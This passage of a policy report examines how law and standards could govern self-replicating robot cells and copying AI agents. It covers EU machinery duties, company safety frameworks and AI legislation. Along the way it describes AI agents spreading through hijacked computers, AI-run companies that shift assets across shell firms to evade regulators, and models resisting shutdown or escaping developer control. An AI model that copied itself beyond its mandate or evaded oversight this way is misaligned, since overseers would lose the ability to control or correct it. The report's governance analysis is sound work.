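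The main sanction against unregistered copies is that banks, airlines and other businesses would refuse to deal with them. The responsible person could also be liable under the agreed terms for any copy made outside the rules. Refusing service could be effective against an agent that has to rent servers or open accounts, if most businesses take part, but it would do little about one that runs on hijacked TV boxes. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their system would prevent someone from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside it. They have not yet tested the system but plan to run simulations.

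### Companies that copy themselves

A register that links every agent to a company is only as reliable as that company. Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute warn that AI systems may soon run companies and could then multiply them as well. Their study, described in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), calls such businesses machine corporations, or M-corps.

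In one scenario, an AI system registers thousands of companies in the Marshall Islands and does business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one company, the group fights the case in court, moves that company's assets to its sister companies and sets up new companies to hold them. Such a company has no human manager to send to prison, so the worst it can face is a fine or dissolution. It gains by breaking the law whenever the expected profit is larger than the expected fine.

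Suppose an M-corp could earn $1 million by breaking a rule, with a 1 in 5 chance of a $3 million fine. The expected fine is $600,000, so breaking the rule is profitable on average. If the M-corp has moved all but $100,000 to its sister companies, it can lose only that much, and its expected loss falls to $20,000. Human owners can also hide assets behind shell companies, but a person has to do the paperwork and may go to prison for it.

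*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that companies run by AI pose no special problem of control, because governments create companies and can dissolve them by due process. This is true of any one company, but it is less reassuring if a group of them can register replacements faster than courts can dissolve the originals.

Company registration is a better place to intervene. A company can't create another company unless a government registers it, so registration is a supplied part, like the robot cell's controllers, and a government can refuse to supply it. Hoel and Aguirre want every company that forms or operates in a country to have at least one identifiable person who actually controls it and is responsible for what it does. Argentina's plans are closer to this than the publicity suggests. President Javier Milei proposed a category of "non-human" corporation in June 2026, but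 the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. In Delaware, a draft bill to let AI agents manage companies has cleared a legislative subcommittee.

A single country with lax rules could keep the supply going. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that international standards against money laundering could cut M-corps off from banks, wherever they are registered. They haven't worked out how far a country may restrict companies formed elsewhere, or how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. If one person could pose for a thousand companies, requiring a responsible human would barely slow the copying, so governments would also need to limit how many companies each person can answer for.

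## Certifying a self-replicating machine under existing safety standards

Most factory machines go into use without any official having seen them. In the European Union, the manufacturer usually assesses the machine, signs a declaration that it meets the safety requirements and fixes a CE marking to it. This works if everyone knows who the manufacturer is and which machines the declaration covers, but neither is obvious when one machine builds another.

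The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains the rules. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Engineers Online's *Wat zijn de nieuwe eisen voor het machineplaatje* (2026), a Dutch article about machine nameplates, still gave that date in November 2026. Suppose a company in Germany buys a robot cell and starts it on 1 February 2027. The cell finishes its first copy 60 days later, on 2 April.

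### Who made the copy

The Regulation covers machinery, meaning roughly a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and a specific application. The robot cell and its copy fit this definition, but the copying agent doesn't, because it is software that runs on ordinary computers.

European Union machinery law defines a manufacturer as any "natural or legal person" who makes machinery and either markets it under their own name or puts it into service for their own use. A robot cell is not a person, so it can't be the manufacturer of its copy, but the company that runs the cell probably is. According to the law's explanatory recitals, a person who builds machinery for their own use has all the duties of any other manufacturer.

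Some doubt remains about what counts as making a machine. The company plainly made the copy if a manager ordered it. If the controller started copying without an order, the company might argue that it had made nothing, but that argument is probably as weak as Bowman's claim that his beans had copied themselves.

The seller of the original machine is a stronger candidate for the role of manufacturer. If the seller charges a fee for every copy and lets the copies carry its brand, it might count as having them manufactured and marketing them under its name. The parties should state in their contract who takes on the manufacturer's duties. The European Commission's guide to the Regulation may also help, but the Commission has so far released only draft chapters and plans to publish the guide in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy.

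The Regulation exempts machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. This exemption may cover prototypes such as the MIT robots. But if a laboratory's machine built a copy for a factory, the copy would not be research equipment, so it would need an assessment that the original never had.

The Regulation gives people at home less relief. It excludes ordinary office machinery but not 3D printers, so someone who prints and assembles a second RepRap for their own use seems to be a manufacturer, who must compile a technical file and affix a CE marking. The same person would not become a manufacturer by making a dangerous change to a printer they already owned, because the Regulation exempts private individuals who modify their own machines.

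### Before the first use

The company must meet its duties by the time it puts the copy into service, that is, first uses it in the EU for its intended purpose. Until then, the company could stockpile finished cells without assessing any of them.

The copy should therefore stand idle on 2 April until the company has assessed it. If the controller starts every new cell automatically, the copy will begin cutting metal before the assessment, and the company will have broken the law within minutes. A lock that only a named employee can release would prevent this and would also stop the copy from building another cell without somebody's approval.

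### The risk assessment

The manufacturer must have the risks assessed. The steps resemble those of the ISO 31000 cycle, but they begin with the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer reduces each risk first by designing out the danger, then by adding protective measures such as guards, and uses warnings and training only for the risk that remains.

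The robot cell's intended use includes building more robot cells. The Regulation requires that products "used or created during" a machine's use do not endanger people, and this wording is broad enough to include a finished cell. The rule appears under materials and mentions fluids in particular, so its drafters were probably thinking of fumes and coolants. If it does apply to finished cells, the seller of the original would have to show that both the original and the cells it builds are safe.

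The number of machines is harder to account for under the Regulation, which defines risk by the probability and degree of an injury in a hazardous situation. Each of 64 cells could therefore pass its own assessment without anyone examining their total risk.

Cells that cooperate are a partial exception. When people arrange and control several machines so that they work as a whole, the Regulation treats them as one machine, and the assessment must include the risks from their interaction. If the cells build the next copy together, every new cell changes the combined machine. The number of pairs that could collide or hand over a part badly grows from one with two cells to 2,016 with 64. The company could keep the assessment manageable by letting cells cooperate only in small, separate groups.

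### Who checks the company's assessment

Under European Union rules, manufacturers of most machinery carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without certification by an outside body, under a procedure called internal production control. The reason given in the recitals is that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore best placed to do the assessment.

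A *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for this work, must assess six categories of product, including vehicle lifts and certain systems that learn. It must also assess another 19 categories, such as circular saws and some presses, unless the manufacturer follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. These are European standards that the Commission has formally recognised, and products that comply with them are presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Neither list includes robot cells or machines that build machines, so the company would normally assess its own copies.

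The company may know less about the machine than the recitals assume, because the seller designed the cell and the cell carried out the work. It must still compile a technical file with a full description of the machine, the risk assessment, drawings, calculations, test reports and an account of how production keeps to the design. The cell carries the drawings, since it needs them to build the copy, but building instructions don't cover why a beam is thick enough or how its designer tested the emergency stop. The seller must show its own file to the authorities on request, but the Regulation doesn't require it to give customers a copy. A buyer who intends to make copies should therefore obtain the file as part of the sale.

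Higher closure can also remove a separate check on safety parts. The Regulation treats a part as a safety component only if someone places it on the market separately. When the company buys a sensor that stops the arms as a person approaches, the sensor's manufacturer has already assessed it under the stricter rules. If a later cell could make its own sensors, nobody would sell them separately, and only the assessment of the whole cell would cover them.

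### The first copy and the sixty-third

Once the company has assessed the first copy, it doesn't have to repeat the assessment for identical ones. The Regulation allows for series production, so some duties apply once per model and others apply to every machine.

| Duty | First copy | 63rd copy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and technical file | The company completes them | The same ones apply while they remain accurate |
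| Declaration of conformity | Someone signs it for the model | The same declaration applies |
| CE marking | The company fixes it before first use | The company fixes another before first use |
| Nameplate | Model, year and manufacturer, plus any serial number | The same |
| Control of production | The company sets up checks | The company keeps checking and allows for changes |

Every copy needs a marking, but one signed declaration can cover 63 copies or 4,000. The company must keep the file and declaration available for at least ten years after each machine enters service.

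The nameplate must carry any serial number "that exists", so a company that doesn't number its cells can put identical plates on all those built in the same year. An inspector who found one crooked cell would then struggle to work out which others came from the same parent.

A further amendment may improve this. Negotiators had provisionally agreed on it by May 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026). It would make digital declarations compulsory from January 2027, according to FEM's *Machinery sector only industry excluded from transition period in Omnibus IV*, a joint industry press release. The European Parliament also wanted a QR code linking directly to each machine's declaration. FEM objects to the cost and the lack of a transition period. That is a reasonable complaint for manufacturers with long development cycles, but a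 code identifying each machine would be valuable when machines build one another.

### A production line that changes every generation

In series production, one factory normally makes many machines. The manufacturer checks the production line, which stays much the same from one machine to the next. But each copy of the robot cell becomes part of the production line.

The Regulation can cover self-replicating machines if the company reads it strictly. Manufacturers must take "adequate account" of changes in the production process. A new cell changes that process when it starts building, so the company should check the cell before it makes another.

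A company that checks each copy only against its parent can also miss errors that build up over generations. Suppose each cell builds a frame 0.02 millimetres more crooked than its own, and the drawings allow an error of 0.1 millimetres. Every copy would closely match its parent, but the fifth generation would only just meet the drawings' tolerance and the sixth would fail.

If every cell finishes one copy of itself every 60 days, the company has 64 cells on day 360, only one of them from the sixth generation. The Regulation provides for sample testing where the risks justify it, but a random sample of ten cells would include the faulty sixth-generation cell only 16 per cent of the time. Sixty days later, eight of 128 cells would be out of tolerance. Testing the cells of the highest generation would find the fault immediately, provided the company knows which they are.

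Involving a notified body wouldn't automatically help. In a *type-examination*, the body examines the design and a specimen that represents the planned production, then issues a certificate for up to five years. The original cell would be a poor specimen if later generations drift from it. Under *unit verification*, the body checks each machine. If each check took three working days, the 63 copies made by day 360 would need 189 working days of inspection, and the 4,032 copies made in the following 360 days would need about 55 full-time inspectors. *Full quality assurance*, in which the body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system, would cope better with growth, but it would still have to include a check on every generation.

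### Substantial modification

Under the Regulation, a person who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine already in service becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine and must assess it again. To count as substantial, the change must be one the original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

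Building a copy doesn't meet this definition, because the original stays as it was. A crooked copy is a faulty product rather than a modified machine, because it was crooked from the start, and the company must correct it or take it out of use. If the company deliberately gives the next copy a longer arm, it has designed a new model or a variant and must update the file and, if necessary, the assessment.

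A more awkward case arises when a company buys a cell that can't copy itself, and an engineer later installs software that lets it build complete cells, which the seller never planned. This change by digital means could turn one machine into 64 within a year. But if the cell performs the same cutting and assembly movements behind the same guards, it may need no new protection. The change would then not be substantial, and nobody would have to reassess the original cell, although each copy would still need a marking and a declaration.

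### Self-evolving behaviour means learning

The Regulation's rules on "self-evolving behaviour" concern machine learning, not self-replication. They require outside assessment only for systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, such as a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the machine's arm. When such a system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system.

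The European Union's recitals justify its rules on self-evolving systems by noting that these systems depend on data, are hard to understand, act with some autonomy and connect to other systems. The recitals exclude software that can't learn and only carries out programmed functions. A cell with a fixed program could therefore build a thousand copies of itself without showing self-evolving behaviour, but a cell that only makes brackets would show it if its safety camera could learn.

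Some of the requirements for self-evolving machines would also work well for self-replicating ones. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not let it act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. If a manufacturer defined the task as building ten cells, building an eleventh would be a breach. This requirement might apply to a cell that learns its work and also copies itself, but it would not apply to one that only copies itself.

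If a self-replicating machine can also learn, a copy may start with settings that its parent learned, so its behaviour on the first day may differ from the behaviour that the company assessed. The Regulation already forbids changes to settings during learning if they could lead to a hazardous situation. The company should apply the same test to settings transferred to a copy.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them in time to apply by 2 August 2028. Since the new text must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, it leaves little room for rules on a cell that copies itself without using AI.

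### ISO 12100 and ISO 10218

Most engineers will follow standards for the details. ISO 12100, from 2010, describes how to assess and reduce any machine's risks, in steps much like the Regulation's. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report by the construction equipment industry association CECE, describes the Commission's aim to carry over most harmonised standards from the old directive.

Under ISO 12100, the designer begins by setting limits on the machine's use, the space it needs and its working life. These limits could be extended to cover copies. For example, they might allow the cell to build ten others, specify the hall where the copies may stand, and end copying after a year. The designer also considers how often people are exposed to a hazard, and that exposure increases as more cells fill the hall. A careful engineer could therefore use ISO 12100 to assess a growing population,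 but one who followed the usual steps for one cell at a time could miss the growth.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers of the robot itself, which is incomplete until someone gives it a tool and a task. Part 2 covers complete robot applications and cells, and is mainly for the integrator, the business that combines the robots, tools and safeguards. A robot cell that builds another does much of the integrator's work, but a business must still take responsibility for the layout, guards and testing. For the first copy, that business would be the company.

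The scope statements of ISO 12100 and ISO 10218 do not single out self-replicating machines. This omission doesn't exclude the robot cell, because both standards apply based on what a machine is and where people use it, regardless of what built it. However, ISO 10218 excludes robots in outer space, so it would not cover a lunar factory.

### Two general standards for AI

Organisations that run AI systems often use broader guidance. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. Independent auditors can certify an organisation against this standard, but not against ISO 31000.

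Neither depends on who or what started an AI system, so both could apply to the copying agent while a company controls it. The NIST framework recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems, retiring them safely and being able to deactivate any that depart from their intended use. The inventory is the most useful of these for managing copies, if it records how many are running. If a company lists "document-processing agent" on one line, its inventory would be the same whether one copy was running or 4,096.

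ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. A company could count every doubling in the number of copies as a significant change. The copying agent would then need a new assessment every 5 days, unless the company capped the number of copies first. The standard also covers documenting the computing resources an AI system uses, which might reveal copies that the inventory missed.

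An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation's management system. It doesn't show that an auditor has examined each agent, and it loses most of its value once a copy runs on a stranger's computer.

### RAND on robots and advanced AI

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, discusses what might happen in a related case, if artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) controlled large numbers of mobile, dexterous robots. The main risk it describes is that an attacker or the AI itself could take over millions of robots that people had already bought, perhaps through one software update.

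They conclude that there are "no straightforward regulatory options" for limiting dangerous combinations of abilities without hindering innovation. The abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous when someone hijacks it. Bans are difficult to agree on and enforce, and companies may design robots that follow the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose. There may also be more robots than inspectors can keep up with.

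Vermeer and colleagues recommend building in safety from the start, requiring a level of security, favouring specialised robots and banning only the worst combinations. They borrow the cybersecurity principle of least functionality, under which a machine should have only the abilities its task requires. They also suggest forbidding general AI from creating or downloading robot controllers unless a person directly authorises and supervises it.

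Their pessimism applies only partly to the robot cell. A robot that can't move or grip is useless for most jobs, but a cell that needs a person's permission to build a copy can still do all its other work. Under least functionality, most customers would receive a cell that can't copy itself, and the rest would receive one with a limit on copying. Regulators could restrict copying with much less loss of usefulness than restricting mobility or dexterity would cause. Restricting copying would not stop someone from hijacking existing cells.

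### The case for leaving the law alone

A copy that a responsible firm makes in its own factory is an ordinary product. Automated machines already build other machines, and the company running a car plant is clearly the manufacturer of the cars its robots weld. Engineering firms have long built equipment for themselves, so the law has a rule for machines that firms build for their own use. A robot cell built by another robot cell can crush a hand in the same ways as one built by people, and the same guards prevent this.

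The firm also controls how many copies are made. Its cells can't make motors or controllers, so each copy needs purchased parts, which leave a record of orders, invoices and deliveries. The firm must correct any fault that appears and tell the authorities if the machine presents a risk. A member state that finds a machine dangerous can demand action even if the machine meets every requirement.

New rules would burden manufacturers, and the European Union notes that about 98 per cent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized. A loose definition of self-replication might cover a factory where lathes cut parts for more lathes, or UBTECH's robot factory, and add paperwork without improving safety. Lawmakers would also be regulating a machine that nobody has built, with no accidents to learn from. Vermeer and colleagues themselves think that existing practices, properly applied,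 could deal with the risks from robots in most settings.

The Commission can also add a category of machinery to the Regulation's lists for stricter assessment without a new law. A category can go on the stricter list if it has a serious inherent risk and there is uncertainty in existing methods for assessing new technology, and self-replicating machines fit that description fairly well.

This case is persuasive for the robot cell as it stands. It becomes weaker if closure rises until the cell can make its own controllers, because invoices would no longer show how many cells exist, or if the controller can order parts without a manager. The powers it relies on are also slower and narrower than they seem. Member states report accident data every five years, and the Machinery Expert Group (2025), which advises the Commission, records that the Commission then has another year to analyse the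 data and propose changes. A worried member state can ask for an immediate assessment, but the Commission must still consider evidence of past harm, which would be scarce for a new machine. It may also use other relevant information, such as calculations.

Recall and withdrawal, the usual remedies for a dangerous product, also fit poorly, because they apply to products that someone has supplied or is about to supply, and the company built the copies for its own use.

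Lawmakers can reasonably wait before creating a new category, but small clarifications that don't affect ordinary manufacturers are worth making earlier because new rules can take years to apply. Lawmakers adopted the Regulation in June 2023 and gave the industry until January 2027 to prepare, which is long enough for the number of robot cells to double almost 22 times.

### The smallest useful changes

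The following additions would apply only to machinery that can build complete, working machinery of its own kind, so they would not cover a lathe that cuts parts for lathes.

| Part of the Regulation | Gap | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a manufacturer | Nobody may have ordered the copy | Whoever operates the machine is the manufacturer of its copies, unless another identified business accepts that role |
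| Nameplate | Serial numbers are optional | Every copy carries its own serial number and its parent's |
| Series production | Random samples can miss inherited faults | The manufacturer checks each new cell against the original design before it builds another |
| Limits of the machine | The number of copies doesn't enter the assessment | The manufacturer sets a maximum number of copies and assesses the risk at that number |
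| Substantial modification | A change that enables copying may not count | Giving a machine the ability to copy itself always counts |
| Control systems | Limits on a machine's task apply mainly to machines that learn | No copy starts work until a person releases it |

The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to these changes. The Commission's power to add safety requirements for AI doesn't cover a cell with a fixed program. The Commission could still use its guide to recommend that companies number their copies and check every generation, but they wouldn't have to follow the recommendation.

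Standards bodies could help with equally small edits. ISO 12100 could list the number of copies alongside the limits on use, space and time. NIST and the drafters of ISO/IEC 42001 could specify that an inventory counts running copies as well as types of system.

If lawmakers made only one change, it should be to require two numbers on the nameplate. An inspector needs to know which cell built which to trace an inherited fault. Together, the two numbers would record this, and engraving them costs almost nothing.

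## Setting limits in company policies, laws and international statements

The machinery rules don't cover the copying agent, because it is software. Since 2023, AI companies, lawmakers and groups of scientists have written limits for such systems, and many of these documents mention self-replication. Companies usually call such a limit a threshold, meaning a stated level of capability at which they must add safeguards or stop. International statements often call it a red line. These limits apply only to AI, so they don't cover a robot cell with a fixed program.

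### What a usable limit needs

A limit on self-replication needs four things before anyone can use it:

1. A definition precise enough for two people to agree on whether a system has reached the limit.
2. A test that can show this.
3. A consequence, such as stricter security or a halt to training.
4. Someone with the power to enforce the consequence.

The NIH's standard for weakened bacteria in the 1970s had all four. It set a maximum escape rate, which biologists could check by counting survivors. A strain that exceeded that rate could not serve as a host in the more secure class, and the NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that ignored the rules.

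For AI, the first problem is often how to define self-replication. The Fudan tests required only a running copy that answered a greeting, while METR's definition also requires the agent to acquire its own computing power. A company that promised to stop training any model "capable of self-replication" might have had to stop in 2024 under the Fudan definition but could have continued under METR's.

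### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set one of the strictest early limits. It graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, including "model autonomy". A model would be rated critical in that category if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction", copy itself out past the security of the time, or do AI research without people. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

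OpenAI would not release a model whose risk remained above medium after safeguards, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical. The definition was demanding because a model had to support itself financially, and renting a server counted only as medium. OpenAI described its levels as speculative, left the details of the tests for later, and gave its own leadership and board the job of enforcing the limit.

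In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divided model autonomy into three parts. It made self-improvement a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards. Autonomous replication became a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, also became a research category.

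A risk must meet five criteria to qualify for tracking. It must have a plausible route to severe harm, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be very large in scale. The harm must also be new, meaning people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it moved replication because its account of the threat was "not yet sufficiently mature", but it didn't specify which criteria replication failed. Measurability seems an unlikely obstacle, because AISI published its replication tests the same year. Novelty is a more likely one, since ordinary worms could already spread and cause great damage in 2021.

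OpenAI also narrowed the definition of replication. A model now qualifies only if it can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, obtain resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model must be able to do all this without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks in another category. Hacking belongs to the cybersecurity category, so an advanced version of the agents in Palisade's tests, which spread by breaking into computers, would probably not count as replication, however well it copied itself.

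This matters less if the cybersecurity threshold works, and in 2026 OpenAI had to apply it. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a model called Astra might have reached the critical level. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. By then, the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. A separate security incident had contributed to the slowdown. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security.

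Two weeks after that report, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release. In 2025, a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to critical capabilities. The episode shows that a threshold can slow a company down at considerable cost. The company still keeps much discretion, since OpenAI rated the model, wrote the safeguards and decided when they were good enough. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework again.

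### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster preparation, but not automatically require stricter safeguards.

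According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but later decided that replication, "at the levels we initially considered", did not justify the stricter standard. In the same update, it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, which it thought could lead to rapid and unpredictable advances.

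Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version of July 2026 has four thresholds: helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, helping experts to develop new ones, sabotage by AI systems in important positions, and automated research. None is specifically about replication, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a model escaping with its weights and operating by itself as one of eight routes to catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage from its models as "very low but not negligible".

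Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

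Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Outside experts must review the substance of a risk report if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves the choice of reviewers, asks for a review, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

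### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind also started with a limit on replication. The first version of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) covered four areas, including autonomy, and set "critical capability levels" at which a model might cause severe harm without further safeguards. The autonomy level described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Read literally, this definition left out a model that spread only through hijacked computers.

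The second version, from February 2025, had no separate area for autonomy. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises the framework's concerns as misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developer's. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the third version, it said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment.

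The latest revision, version 3.1 (April 2026), adds a lower set of capability levels and merges the misalignment and AI research areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement overall but finds that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

### Did the companies loosen the limits as the ability grew?

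| Company | Original treatment of replication | First major change | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: critical, so development stops | April 2025: a research category with no threshold | The 2025 framework still applied in September |
| Anthropic | September 2023: triggers stricter safeguards | October 2024: a checkpoint that triggers more tests | July: no separate threshold, but a route to sabotage |
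| Google DeepMind | May 2024: a critical capability level | February 2025: no separate area for autonomy | April: one area for misalignment and AI research |

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of becoming less cautious "in near-perfect lockstep" with their models' growing ability. The dates don't support that. The two percentages come from Palisade's tests of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. All three companies had made the first major change in the table before Opus 4 came out, and only Anthropic's 2026 rewrite falls within the period of the jump. The article's timeline also lists Anthropic's late-2024 change out of order, after an entry for May 2025.

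The accusation is right about the direction of change over a longer period. Success rates in AISI's replication tests rose steeply between 2023 and 2025, and during roughly the same years OpenAI and Anthropic removed the automatic consequences they had attached to replication. Live in the Future blames commercial incentives. The documents don't establish what motivated the companies, but they are enough to judge the reasons the companies gave.

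Anthropic's reason is fairly good. Even small models have since copied themselves in tests, so a threshold that the simplest kind of copying could cross was probably too low. But a low threshold can be raised, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI replaced its original limit with a stricter test of replication.

OpenAI's reason is weaker, because a company may not understand a threat well until the threat is close. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argues that it is hopeless to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", especially for autonomous replication. OpenAI can't halt development for every danger somebody imagines, but its own staff had described the danger of replication two years earlier, and tests for it already existed.

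A better threshold might use the reproduction number, which is the average number of working copies each copy produces. A company could run an agent for 30 days on an isolated network with ordinary defences, without telling the agent where the vulnerable computers are. If the reproduction number exceeded one, the company would have to treat the model's weights as too dangerous to publish and protect them accordingly. This test would cost more than existing tests and would need repeating as defences changed, but it would measure whether a population of copies could sustain itself, which a single successful copy does not show.

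METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies of this general type. Each policy binds only the company that wrote it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has agreed only to the terms of its licence.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions self-replication in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide how the law is interpreted but doesn't create a duty or a ban. The recital lists risks identified in international discussions, including the risk of models making copies of themselves, or "self-replicating". Live in the Future wrote that the Act "does not specifically address self-replication", which is true of the articles but misses the recital.

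The binding duties apply to companies that put general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" on the EU market. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Publishing a model's weights under an open licence doesn't exempt the company from these duties.

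The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but smaller models can also replicate. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens, would need about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 15 per cent of the threshold. A model of that size was among those that copied themselves in the Fudan tests. The Commission may consider a model's autonomy when deciding whether to designate it as having systemic risk, but a model below the threshold is covered by the systemic-risk rules only if the Commission designates it.

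Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories must assess four kinds of systemic risk, including loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists self-replication as a possible source of this risk. Each company defines its own risk levels, which must be measurable, and decides what safeguards each level requires.

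OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet the Code, shows the effect of this freedom. Its definition of loss of control closely follows the Code's, but its list of sources of loss of control includes misalignment, self-improvement and deception, and not self-replication. None of its three levels mentions replication either. The closest match is an example at the highest level, a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls the levels exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

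The EU's rules are strong on two of the four requirements, enforcement and consequences, but largely leave the definition and the test to the companies. The Commission could improve this without a new law by asking each signatory how it tests for replication and what result would make it withhold a model.

The duties for systemic risk fall on a model's provider, usually the company that developed it, and not on someone who merely runs a downloaded copy. Someone who modifies a model can become its provider, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. A hobbyist who did this and then told the model to spread would break other laws, but probably not the Act's rules on systemic risk.

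### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of its duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

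The law doesn't mention self-replication. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves one of a few kinds of behaviour, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. An agent that escaped and copied itself would meet this definition only if it could cause harm on that scale.

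Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the copying agent would multiply eightfold in that time. Loss of control counts as such an incident if it causes death or injury, so an escape that has hurt nobody yet might not have to be reported on that ground. It could still count as an incident if the model deceived its developer in a way that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe.

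SB 53 is most useful for limiting replication because it can turn a company's promise into a legal duty. If a developer's published framework required it to halt training when a model could sustain a population of copies, California could penalise it for continuing. OpenAI's original limit would have been enforceable in this way if it had remained in force and appeared in the framework the company publishes under the law. As it stands, the state can enforce only what companies choose to include. GovAI notes that company frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules, so what companies leave out may be missing from several laws.

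According to Live in the Future, no jurisdiction required companies to disclose that a model could replicate autonomously as of May 2026. The article proposes requiring companies to publish the results of replication tests. This would be a modest improvement, because outsiders could argue about the results even where the law sets no threshold.

### The law that convicted Robert Morris

An older kind of law covers the person these newer ones miss. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits unauthorised access to computers, whatever program someone uses. In 1990, a jury convicted Robert Morris under it for releasing his worm, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. He argued that he hadn't meant to do damage, but an appeals court ruled the following year that prosecutors only had to prove he had intended the unauthorised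 access.

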